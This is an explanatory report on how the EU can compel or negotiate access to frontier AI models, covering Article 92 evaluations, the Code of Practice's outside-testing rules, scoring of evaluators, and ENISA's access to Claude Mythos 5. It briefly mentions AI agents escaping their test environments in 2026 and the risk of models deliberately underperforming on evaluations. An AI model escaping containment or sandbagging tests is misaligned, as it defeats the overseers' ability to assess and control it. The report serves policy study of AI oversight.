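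Ostrel would also want to know which of the Commission's later demands it could challenge. *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* (Crofts, 2026) reports that judges at a hearing in the Nuctech case explored whether the company could contest follow-up decisions requiring it to hand over data. An evaluation could easily produce similar disputes, for example if officials asked for log-probabilities a week after the first tests.

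The court has wider powers over a fine than over an access decision. It can annul an unlawful access decision but can't replace it with its own. For fines, Article 101 gives it "unlimited jurisdiction", so it can set a different amount from the Commission's, and a provider that appeals risks a higher fine.

### Providers with little in the EU

The Act covers foreign providers that sell in the EU, but enforcing a decision against them is harder. Under the EU treaties, the Commission can enforce a fine in every member state through the national courts. It could pursue a provider's European bank accounts or perhaps money that European customers owe the provider. It has no comparable way to collect a fine in the United States or China, where courts would be unlikely to enforce a foreign regulator's penalty.

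Having a representative in the EU solves only part of this problem. Article 92 requires "the providers … or its representative" to supply what the Commission requests. But the representative could be a small service company with no access to the model, and Article 101 provides for fines on providers, not on representatives.

Article 93 has the same weakness. Its requests go to the provider, and it doesn't let the Commission make internet companies block a foreign service. A provider with no European assets could therefore ignore a withdrawal request and keep serving users online. It would still struggle to sell to European banks and hospitals, which wouldn't want to depend on a model subject to such a request.

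### When the home government forbids access

A provider may want to comply, but its home country may forbid it. American limits on sharing Claude Mythos raise this problem, but the EU courts' main guidance so far comes from the Nuctech case. Nuctech's subsidiaries argued that they couldn't access the data held in China and that Chinese law, including criminal law, prohibited such access.

The court's president was unconvinced, noting that companies could escape scrutiny by storing data abroad if the Commission couldn't ask for it, according to DLA Piper (2024). He also found that the subsidiaries had made only general assertions about Chinese law and hadn't shown that it stopped them from answering. A&O Shearman's *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* concludes that companies in this position may need an exemption from the Chinese authorities, or risk penalties under both legal systems.

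The conflict became much more explicit on 15 May 2026, when China's justice ministry ordered Chinese entities not to assist the EU's investigation of Nuctech. This was the first use of Chinese rules introduced in April, as reported in AsiaOne's *China orders entities not to comply with EU probe into Nuctech*. The order applies to any organisation or individual, according to Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into Chinese company constitutes unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026). The Commission replied that its requests were standard measures and that EU rules didn't distinguish between companies by nationality.

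A Chinese AI company with an order like that could prove a real conflict, which Nuctech's subsidiaries failed to do in 2024. But it would have a weaker argument about access. The subsidiaries could say that the servers belonged to their parent company, whereas a provider can hardly claim that it has no access to its own model.

The foreign ban probably wouldn't excuse the refusal, since Article 101 contains no exception for conflicting laws and the provider would be refusing knowingly. The ban could reduce the fine, because a company facing prosecution at home is less to blame than one protecting its sales. The Commission could also look for access that the ban allows. For example, if a government forbids the export of weights, evaluators might still test the model through an API while the weights stay in that country.

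### Leaving the EU market

A provider could also withdraw its model from the EU. It would have to stop selling the model there, along with its own products built on it. European companies that use the model would then need a replacement, possibly at short notice.

Leaving the EU market would cost most large providers far more than a fine. If Ostrel earned €8 billion of its €40 billion annual turnover in the EU, the maximum fine of €1.2 billion (3% of its total turnover) would equal about eight weeks of its EU sales. But for a provider that earns less than 3% of its turnover in the EU, the maximum fine would exceed a full year of EU sales.

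But the Commission has five years to fine a provider for refusing access, even if the provider has since left the EU market. It is less clear whether the provider would still have to give access to the model. The Commission could argue that its access decision remains in force, particularly if copies of the model are still running in European products. If none are, the provider could reply that the model no longer poses a systemic risk in the EU. That argument would be weak for Ostrel's model, since an attacker outside the EU could still use it to hack a hospital in the EU.

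## The Code of Practice: outside testing arranged by the provider

The AI Office may already have much of the evidence it would seek in an Article 92 evaluation. Most of the leading Western providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter commits signatories to test their most powerful models, let outsiders test them too, and send the results to the AI Office.

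Independent experts wrote the Code, which has chapters on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text with a statement from its chairs and vice-chairs, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have such models.

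### Legal effect

Providers must meet the duties in Article 55, and they can choose to sign the Code as one way to show that they do. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

However, following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The Act reserves a presumption of compliance for providers that follow official European standards, although the French law firm UGGC Avocats says in its guide, *AI Act*, that signatories of the Code receive it.

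Article 92 has no exception for signatories, so the Commission could investigate the risks of Ostrel's model even if Ostrel fully followed the Code. But it couldn't fine Ostrel merely for breaking the Code. It would have to show that Ostrel's testing fell short of Article 55, although a broken promise to test properly would be evidence of that.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that, for signatories, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. The think tank interface argues that the Code shows how the Commission is likely to interpret the Act, so providers that haven't signed have reason to read it too.

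### Who has signed and who hasn't

In September 2026 the Commission's list of signatories had 21 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter doesn't yet affect them. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that by the end of July, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI had published an outline of how its safety and security work matches the Code.

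xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has made the same commitments on outside testing as OpenAI and Google. It must show in other ways that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the Code. RPC's *Navigating the AI Act* reports that Meta argued the Code creates legal uncertainty and goes beyond the AI Act, and that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called it overreach. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek aren't on the list of signatories either.

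Providers that haven't signed the Code must explain to the AI Office which measures they have taken instead. They can also expect "a larger number of requests for information and requests for access", according to the Commission's guidelines, as quoted by Skadden (2025). Paul, Weiss, another law firm, specifies that this includes access for evaluating models.

There is a practical reason for treating non-signatories differently, although it may look like a penalty for refusing to sign a voluntary code. Signatories send the AI Office regular reports in a standard form, while the Office has to ask other providers for the same information. The guidelines can't relax the conditions in Article 92, so the Commission would still have to meet them before demanding access to a model from Meta.

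### The tests a signatory must run

Under Measure 1.2, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it places a model on the market, and run lighter tests at set points during development. The full assessment must cover at least the four risks in Appendix 1.4: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The first four lots of the AI Office's 2025 tender cover the same risks, so the Office should eventually have its own tests to compare with the providers'.

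Measure 3.2 requires model evaluations that are at least state of the art and include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour nobody predicted. Appendix 3.1 also requires the results to be accurate, reproducible by others, and informative about the model's behaviour outside the test.

Appendix 3.2 covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Testers may need to write better instructions, give the model more tools or train it further. Signatories must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and must reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Appendix 3.3 also requires signatories to test their safeguards, including against people trying to break them.

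Ostrel's cyber tests would fail these standards, because a criminal would attempt each of the 40 tasks more than once and try to get past the safety filters.

### What the AI Office learns from a Model Report

The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report, which Commitment 7 of the Code requires for each model, although one report can cover several closely related models. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify its decision that the risks are acceptable and to describe what would make that justification fail. Measure 7.3 covers the evidence, and much of it is what an evaluator would ask for first:

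- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the method of elicitation
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
- the access and other resources that internal and external testers received

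The samples let the Office check a provider's work without access to the model. If Ostrel's software had crashed during some of the runs and recorded them as failures, the samples might reveal it. But if one run in ten had crashed, five random samples would include a crashed run only 41% of the time, compared with more than 99% for 50 samples. So the Office should ask for more samples whenever a surprising result matters.

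Under Measure 7.4, the provider must include any available reports from its outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators. If it used none, it must justify that. Outside evaluators can also tell the AI Office directly what access they had, so the Office doesn't have to rely on the provider's account.

The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the AI Office may not see the evidence until customers already have the model. Under Measure 7.7, a provider acting in good faith can send most of the report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends an interim report justifying the release. The Code doesn't require the Office's approval for a release. Reports must be unredacted except where national security law requires redactions, an exception that could become important for American providers.

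Providers send formal documents through an official platform called EU SEND, according to the European Commission. A signatory must update the report when its reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold, for example after a serious incident. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Measure 10.2 requires it to publish a summary, but only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

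### When outsiders have to test the model

Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. It allows two exceptions.

A provider can skip outside testing for a particular risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. Under Appendix 2, the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't materially increase the risk, and must not have changed in ways that make it more dangerous. The older model must have gone through the Code's full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out.

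The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* points out that a provider will usually make this comparison with its own earlier models, because it seldom knows enough about a competitor's. The exception makes sense for a cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested. It should rarely cover a new flagship, which providers build to outperform the last one. But Appendix 2 doesn't clearly stop a provider from comparing each model with a predecessor that skipped outside testing, so several minor increases in ability could add up without any outsider testing the result.

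The other exception covers a provider that can't find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. It must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, but the Code sets no minimum pay. Ostrel could therefore offer little or no pay in its call, receive no suitable applications and claim the exception. However, the AI Office could ask to see the call and the replies.

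Evaluators must know the risk in question, have experience testing models, protect the information they receive and agree to keep commercial secrets. The Code's glossary defines "independent external" as having no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider. Paid evaluators could still qualify, but the definition doesn't specify how much money from one provider would make an evaluator dependent.

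### What access they get

Outside evaluators are entitled to the same kinds of resources as the provider's own testing teams. Appendix 3.4 lists these resources and qualifies the most sensitive ones with "as appropriate". They include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its written reasoning, its activations (the signals inside the model as it works), gradients, and the raw scores behind its choice of words. Evaluators also need relevant information, such as earlier test results, and enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them.

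The appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Anthropic may still have complied with the Code, since the figure is only an example and Anthropic may have relied on other evaluators as well. But an AI Office official who saw such a short test in a Model Report would have good reason to ask what the evaluators had left out.

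Measure 3.5 adds a separate right of access after release. Providers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and the written reasoning of both where it exists. Providers can give this access through an API, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the weights. The measure doesn't apply to models that qualify as similarly safe or safer.

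The table compares these terms with an Article 92 evaluation.

| | Before release (Appendices 3.4 and 3.5) | After release (Measure 3.5) | Article 92 evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the testers | The provider | The provider, under criteria it publishes | The Commission |
| Version with fewest safeguards | As appropriate | Yes | If the decision specifies it and the provider can't successfully object |
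| Written reasoning | As appropriate | Yes, if available | If the decision specifies it |
| Access to the model's internals | Activations, gradients and raw scores, as appropriate | Not required | Can include weights |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | Not specified | Set by the Commission |
| Computing power | An adequate budget | Not specified | Decision may set minimum speed and capacity |
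| Publication | Evaluators keep control, subject to confidentiality | Provider can normally delay it by at most 30 business days | Not required |

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, a provider also may not retaliate against evaluators for testing its models or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Nor may it train its models on the evaluators' test questions without permission.

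Under the Code, a provider may not store or analyse an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs before release without express permission. This weakens the industry's objection to the clause in the procedural regulation that lets the Commission require providers to switch off logging. OpenAI and Microsoft have both signed the Code, yet they belong to BSA, one of the trade associations that objected. The regulation could still go further than the Code if the Commission demanded that providers stop recording logins.

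### How a Model Report affects an Article 92 request

To run a compliance check, the AI Office needs to show that the information it requested under Article 91 is insufficient. A Model Report doesn't formally count as such information, because the provider sends it under the Code. The Office would still have to send a request, but it could use the report to decide what to ask for. Measure 10.1 also requires signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards, which the Office can request later.

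Suppose Ostrel's report described 100 attempts at each of the 40 tasks, with and without safeguards, and included a similar result from an outside firm with full access. The Commission would struggle to call that information insufficient unless it had specific contrary evidence, such as the Belgian customer's break-in. It could still rely on the systemic-risk ground, which applies even if the information is sufficient, but Ostrel would ask why the Commission needed to repeat the tests.

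If the report described only one attempt per task and no outside testing, the Commission could base most of its access decision on those gaps. It could request the version without safeguards, because Ostrel hadn't tested it, and enough capacity to run the missing attempts. A provider therefore has some influence over how much access the Commission will later want.

Providers have some incentive to write vague reports. A frank report that a model can break into hospital networks gives the Commission a reason to investigate systemic risk, while a vague report about the same model might not. The Commission could reduce this incentive by treating candour as a reason to trust a provider's other results, and by responding to vague reports with detailed questions.

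### Should providers rely on their own testers?

The best legal argument for relying on a company's own testers comes from the Act. Recital 114 allows adversarial testing to be internal or independent and external, as appropriate, and Article 55 doesn't explicitly require outside evaluators. Meta can therefore argue that the Code made external testing the default when the Act left it optional. The European Commission, however, describes external evaluators as a key element in assessing and reducing risks under Article 55(1)(b). A court might well accept internal testing by a company that hadn't signed the Code, but the company would have to prove that the testing was thorough.

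There are also practical arguments for testing in-house. A company's own staff already know its software and can test a model repeatedly during training. Each outsider who gets a version without safeguards could leak it or lose a password, and the Code requires extra security for this kind of access.

Outside evaluators also can't fix the weaknesses in the science of evaluation. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, says it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher and one of the Code's vice-chairs, adds that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex. These weaknesses don't justify leaving testing to the company alone, because when results are hard to interpret,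 whoever interprets them has more influence over the conclusion.

Critics argue that the Code depends too much on what companies say about themselves. The provider defines what counts as acceptable risk (Measure 4.1), picks the outside evaluators and writes the report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, has criticised a system in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that she called for independent oversight. *Audit Cards* (2025) notes that audited companies in other industries have had strong incentives to game the audits and influence how the results appear.

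The random samples and outside reports address part of this criticism, because a company would find it harder to hide a bad test than if it only had to give assurances. But the AI Office can't rerun a test from a Model Report, and evaluators chosen by the provider may want to be hired again. The AI Office has therefore started to examine the evaluators as well.

### Scoring the evaluators

On 15 July 2026, the AI Office held an online workshop on the requirements for outside evaluators. Of the 20 organisations it selected, 19 took part. The Office presented a proposal for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should have expertise in the risk they are testing, have the skills to run evaluations, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

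Participants responded positively overall but raised some concerns. They asked the Office to clarify parts of the scoring system and suggested ways to score financial and management independence. The Office responded on 21 October with a report setting out its current views, which it can change as the field develops.

The European Commission's June invitation, *Call for participants* (2026), required applicants to have experience in evaluating models or a record of influential work on AI governance. Some of the organisations that commented on the criteria may therefore later be scored under them. These organisations know the work best, but they also have an interest in criteria they can meet.

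Financial independence will be the hardest thing to score. Suppose a nonprofit with 15 employees gets 60% of its income from Ostrel, while a large consultancy gets only 1% from Ostrel but also helps sell Ostrel's products. The nonprofit looks worse under the Code's definition because it depends more on Ostrel for income. But the consultancy may have more to gain from pleasing Ostrel, because a bad result could hurt sales that benefit both companies. A good scoring system would have to count both an evaluator's income from the provider and its stake in the provider's sales.

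The Code has no licensing scheme, so a provider doesn't need the Office's permission to hire an evaluator with a low score. But a low score on independence would give the Office a better reason to give little weight to the evaluator's favourable findings and to ask for its own access.

### Evaluators inside the company

The Office's next workshop, planned for January 2027, will cover embedded evaluation. The European Commission's November *Call for participants* defines this as giving independent outside evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. In an ordinary outside test, evaluators get a model and some weeks to work on it. Embedded evaluators could also find out why a worrying behaviour developed during training or why the company's staff missed it.

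Outside testing gained support after AI agents escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. Meta, which had refused to sign the EU's more detailed Code of Practice, thus accepted some outside assessment.

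Anthropic acted first, naming the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, Anthropic will pay directly for the work, and it and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture therefore doesn't meet the standard that a group of evaluators proposed in an open letter, which is that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

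METR got much deeper access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR still can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly criticise without revealing what they cover.

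Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is in the third tier, with similar publication rights and access like an employee's. The biosecurity group SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is also an AI Office contractor, so the Commission would have to consider its work for Anthropic before appointing it to evaluate Claude.

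The first tier's approval requirement fits poorly with the Code, which normally doesn't let a provider block publication for more than 30 business days. Anthropic could answer that this rule protects people who test a released model, whereas SecureBio is reviewing a document. That may be right for SecureBio's current work, but it wouldn't be if Anthropic applied the same requirement to evaluators who get access under Measure 3.5.

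OpenAI moved more slowly. In October, it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks. By then it had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Embedded evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk to them, and Balesni said his former colleagues were afraid to do so.

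Many of the AI Office's questions for January concern the same disputes:

- **Access:** Should evaluators see models that the company uses only internally, training data, logs and incident records? Should the company warn them about new training methods?
- **Duration:** Should they stay permanently, for a fixed term or return periodically? Who settles a dispute if they want to widen the assessment?
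- **Publication:** Can they publish the terms of their work and the access the company refused? On what grounds may the company redact or delay a report, and for how long?

The Office also asks whether evaluators should rotate or observe a waiting period between jobs, and whether a regulator such as the AI Office should grade them.

As examples of the approach, the invitation cites a white paper by GovAI, an AI policy research institute, and a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It also lists the Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* as examples of what applicants could propose. The Forum's letter is apparently the one that objects to outside business ties. METR made its own proposal in October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about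 redactions and limits on access.

The Office will choose participants based on their proposals and combine the proposals into a document for discussion. The workshop can't oblige a provider to admit anyone, but its conclusions could influence what the Office regards as state-of-the-art evaluation, which Article 55 requires.

Embedded evaluation could also make Article 92 easier to use. The procedural regulation lets the Commission ask for any level of access that a provider's employees have. Once Anthropic has given METR's staff that kind of access for months, it will be harder for the company to argue that giving the Commission's evaluators similar access would be unsafe. Anthropic could still point to differences in security or to the information it withholds from METR, but it would have to explain why those differences matter for the Commission's evaluation.

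## Negotiated access to Claude Mythos and OpenAI's cyber model

EU bodies have also gained access to leading models by invitation. Since September 2026, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplies only to organisations it has approved. The two sides negotiated this access for months, and there is no public sign that the Commission used Article 92.

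### April: Britain tests Mythos

Anthropic previewed Mythos in early April. The model finds weaknesses in software and can combine several into a complete attack. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos* reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Mythos exploited a weakness by itself 72.4% of the time, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 almost never did. A criminal could use that skill to break into a company, but the company could also use it to find and repair the weaknesses first.

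To give defenders a head start, Anthropic restricted Mythos to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Google, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Members may use the model only for defence. The UK's AI Security Institute was the only partner outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026).

The British results were public by May. Raconteur's *Anthropic denies EU access to Mythos, so OpenAi rides to the rescue* reports that Mythos passed 68.6% of the institute's expert-level cyber tasks and was the first model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. EU authorities had no results of their own. Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank told banks that the lack of access was no excuse for inaction and made preparing for attacks more urgent.

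### May: OpenAI makes an offer

On 7 May, OpenAI announced a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). Four days later, it said it planned to offer the AI Office access to both GPT-5.5 and the cyber model, according to *OpenAI plans to give EU access to latest ChatGPT model* (Newman and Figueiredo, 2026). Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI also intended the preview for European businesses, governments and cybersecurity authorities, provided their security teams passed its vetting.

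The Commission said access would let it "follow deployment of the model very closely, and address security concerns". That sounds like supervision, although the Commission hadn't yet decided who would use the model.

Talks with Anthropic were going more slowly. The Decoder reported that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with the company about Mythos, and that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided a journalist's question about whether it had asked for access. According to Raconteur, the meetings hadn't dealt directly with access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* says Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

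OpenAI had its own reasons to help, since the Commission was considering whether to classify ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which would bring heavier duties under the Digital Services Act. But the model OpenAI offered, GPT-5.5, was strong, passing 71.4% of the British institute's expert-level tasks, slightly more than Mythos.

Raconteur went too far in inferring from these scores that European institutions could now protect themselves as well as if they had Mythos. Two models with similar scores may still find different weaknesses, so an attacker with Mythos might find some that a bank had missed when it checked its software with GPT-5.5.

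### June to August: the terms, and Washington

On 1 June, Regnier confirmed that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos. The company had made the offer at a meeting in San Francisco the week before. Techzine, citing Bloomberg's sources, reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. To join, the agency would have had to accept the programme's restriction to defensive work.

However, the two sides hadn't agreed on the terms. Info.sk reported that one open question was what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. The article doesn't explain what this access was, but it may have meant the data Anthropic would receive when ENISA used the model, since anyone who asks a model on a company's servers to look for flaws in a program normally has to send it the program.

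In June the US government forced Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Mythos 5, the new version for approved partners, and to Fable 5, the version for the general public, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It later lifted the restrictions and let Anthropic restore access gradually. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the restrictions were eased but that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain even then.

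These restrictions would also have seriously hindered an Article 92 evaluation, because a ban on foreign users rules out even API testing from abroad. The Commission could perhaps have hired American experts to test the model in the United States, if the ban allowed them to work for a foreign government. Otherwise Anthropic would have had to break either the American order or the European one.

The Commission described the general problem in July, in the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It wrote that "non-transparent, foreign-led processes" often determine whether Europeans can get models with advanced cyber skills. Its main answer is a "Blueprint for structured access", due in the last quarter of 2026. This guidance is meant to set out:

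- criteria for deciding which EU institutions, national authorities, infrastructure operators, security firms and researchers should get access
- security conditions for the organisations that receive it
- a way for providers to tell the EU early about planned access programmes
- what the EU should do if a provider or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access

The Blueprint won't create new obligations for providers. The Commission is also considering joint purchasing with member states when Europe needs timely access to a model for general use. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* predicts that the plan, if it succeeds, will reduce Europe's reliance on the United States and China for access to frontier models. That seems optimistic for the parts of the plan about access. Joint purchasing might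 get Europe better terms for American models, but the US government could still cut off access to them.

### September: ENISA starts testing

On 10 September, Regnier announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, thanks to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) points out that Anthropic's approved partners had by then been using Mythos 5 for three months. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, with improvements in cybersecurity and biology, on 1 September, but ENISA didn't get that version.

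Britain's early lead in access to Mythos may not have lasted. Business Standard cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the British institute, which had access to the first Mythos, didn't get Mythos 5.1 either.

Regnier also said that ENISA had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express as *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). AFP mentions testing only for Mythos 5, but Bénin Web TV's *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026), drawing on Reuters, reports that the Commission confirmed ENISA had begun testing both. ENISA therefore appears to be testing Astra too. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, so ENISA received it within about a week. None of these reports specifies whether ENISA received Astra with its ordinary safeguards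 or with fewer.

In October, ENISA's director, Juhan Lepassaar, said that the agency was also testing a couple of Chinese models with public weights. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it had access to advanced Google models as well. The Commission's Joint Research Centre is also studying Chinese models, which it runs on its own secure computers without having asked the developers for special access or licences. Officials can therefore examine these models' weights without negotiating, which ENISA is not known to be able to do with Mythos.

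ENISA doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. In *EU cybersecurity chief*, an ERR News interview from shortly after the tests began, Lepassaar said his experts compare current AI to an enormous boost for a hacker. He described the models as very good at finding weaknesses, quite good at exploiting them and poor at repairing them. He added that the latest models can combine small, individually harmless flaws into a way of breaking in. These remarks may draw on ENISA's tests, but he didn't name a model or give any figures. Sardegna Live's *Cybersicurezza, l'allarme dell'Enisa* covers his presentation of ENISA's 2026 cybersecurity report to the European Parliament and mentions Mythos 5 only as an example of the threat.

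ENISA may be silent because it is still testing, because Anthropic's terms restrict what it can publish, or because it wants to keep newly found flaws secret until software companies have fixed them. Outsiders can learn more about what these models can do from the British institute than from ENISA.

### Why Article 92 played no visible part

The Commission couldn't enforce Article 92 until 2 August, so it had no power to compel access to Mythos in May or June. But it was already using the prospect of that power in May, when Regnier said that once enforcement began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos.

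After 2 August, the Commission could have tried to use its evaluation powers to get access. Mythos 5 would have been a natural subject for an investigation of systemic risk. Anthropic could have replied that releasing a model to selected partners doesn't place it on the EU market, and the Act doesn't clearly settle that point.

Compelling Anthropic to give access might not have been much faster at that stage. Suppose the Commission had consulted the AI Board in advance and sent Anthropic a decision on 10 August, the day the procedural regulation entered into force. With a deadline of 15 working days, as in the Ostrel example, Anthropic would have had until 31 August to provide access to the model. ENISA got negotiated access by 10 September, without a court case.

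ENISA's access also served a different purpose, because the agency helps EU institutions and member states defend against cyberattacks and doesn't enforce the AI Act against model providers. The Commission could perhaps appoint ENISA as an outside expert for an Article 92 evaluation, but it hasn't announced such an appointment.

Article 55 only sets out providers' duties, but BDM describes the tests as an application of it and says it allows regulators to examine models directly. Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra* makes the same mistaken claim.

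The Commission keeps defensive testing separate from enforcement. ENISA and the Joint Research Centre are building a testing platform where organisations such as energy companies and hospitals can try AI tools on mock networks. The Commission says the platform isn't meant for checking whether models comply with the AI Act. Users will need their own accounts with the model providers, so the platform won't help anyone Anthropic has turned away. A separate European centre for evaluating models, planned for 2027, is supposed to support the AI Office's work.

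ENISA's findings could still help the AI Office. If ENISA found that Mythos 5 could break into hospital networks, the Commission could cite this as a reason to demand its own access. Glasswing members may share their findings with regulators, but it isn't clear whether ENISA's final agreement follows the programme's rules.

### What ENISA received and what Article 92 allows

Neither Anthropic nor the Commission has published the agreement, so much of the comparison has to stay open.

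| | ENISA's access to Mythos 5 | Article 92 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | ENISA | The AI Office or experts the Commission appoints |
| Who sets the terms | Anthropic and the EU, by agreement | The Commission, subject to review by the EU courts |
| Purpose | Probably defence | Checking compliance or investigating systemic risk |
| Version | Mythos 5 only | Any version the Act covers, if it suits the evaluation |
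| Version without safeguards | Not public | Possible, though the provider may contest it |
| Weights and source code | No sign of either | Possible |
| Provider's records of the tests | Not public | The Commission can limit them to keep the tests confidential |
| If the provider refuses or withdraws access | No known penalty | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

Article 92 gives the Commission much more control over how it tests a model. But it is a power to evaluate, so the Commission couldn't use it to obtain Mythos for a bank that wanted to find flaws in its own software. Only Anthropic could give the bank that access, and ENISA's defensive work depends on similar permission. Much of the argument in May confused the need to evaluate models with the need to use them for defence. Elderson was worried about banks that had to defend themselves, and even a fully enforceable Article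 92 would have done little to help them directly.

### Goodwill or a power in reserve?

The Decoder concluded in May that European regulators depend on AI companies to give them access. Events since then mostly support this. Anthropic chose when to offer access and to which body, and ENISA still didn't get the newest version. OpenAI was quicker, but its help was also voluntary. The Commission's complaint about foreign-led processes shows that it sees this dependence as a problem.

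There is also a good case that voluntary access works and the Commission can reserve compulsion for companies that refuse. By October, ENISA had access to models from three leading American developers. It got access to Astra almost immediately, much faster than the Commission could have through a formal decision. The British institute tested Mythos in the spring, though it had no power to compel Anthropic.

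The prospect of compulsion under Article 92 may also have helped secure access. Regnier's warning came before Anthropic's offer, and ENISA got its access less than six weeks after the Article 92 power became enforceable. But parliamentary pressure, OpenAI's competing offer and the easing of the American restrictions could also explain the timing. Anthropic hasn't publicly given its reasons, so it is hard to know how much the prospect of compulsion mattered.

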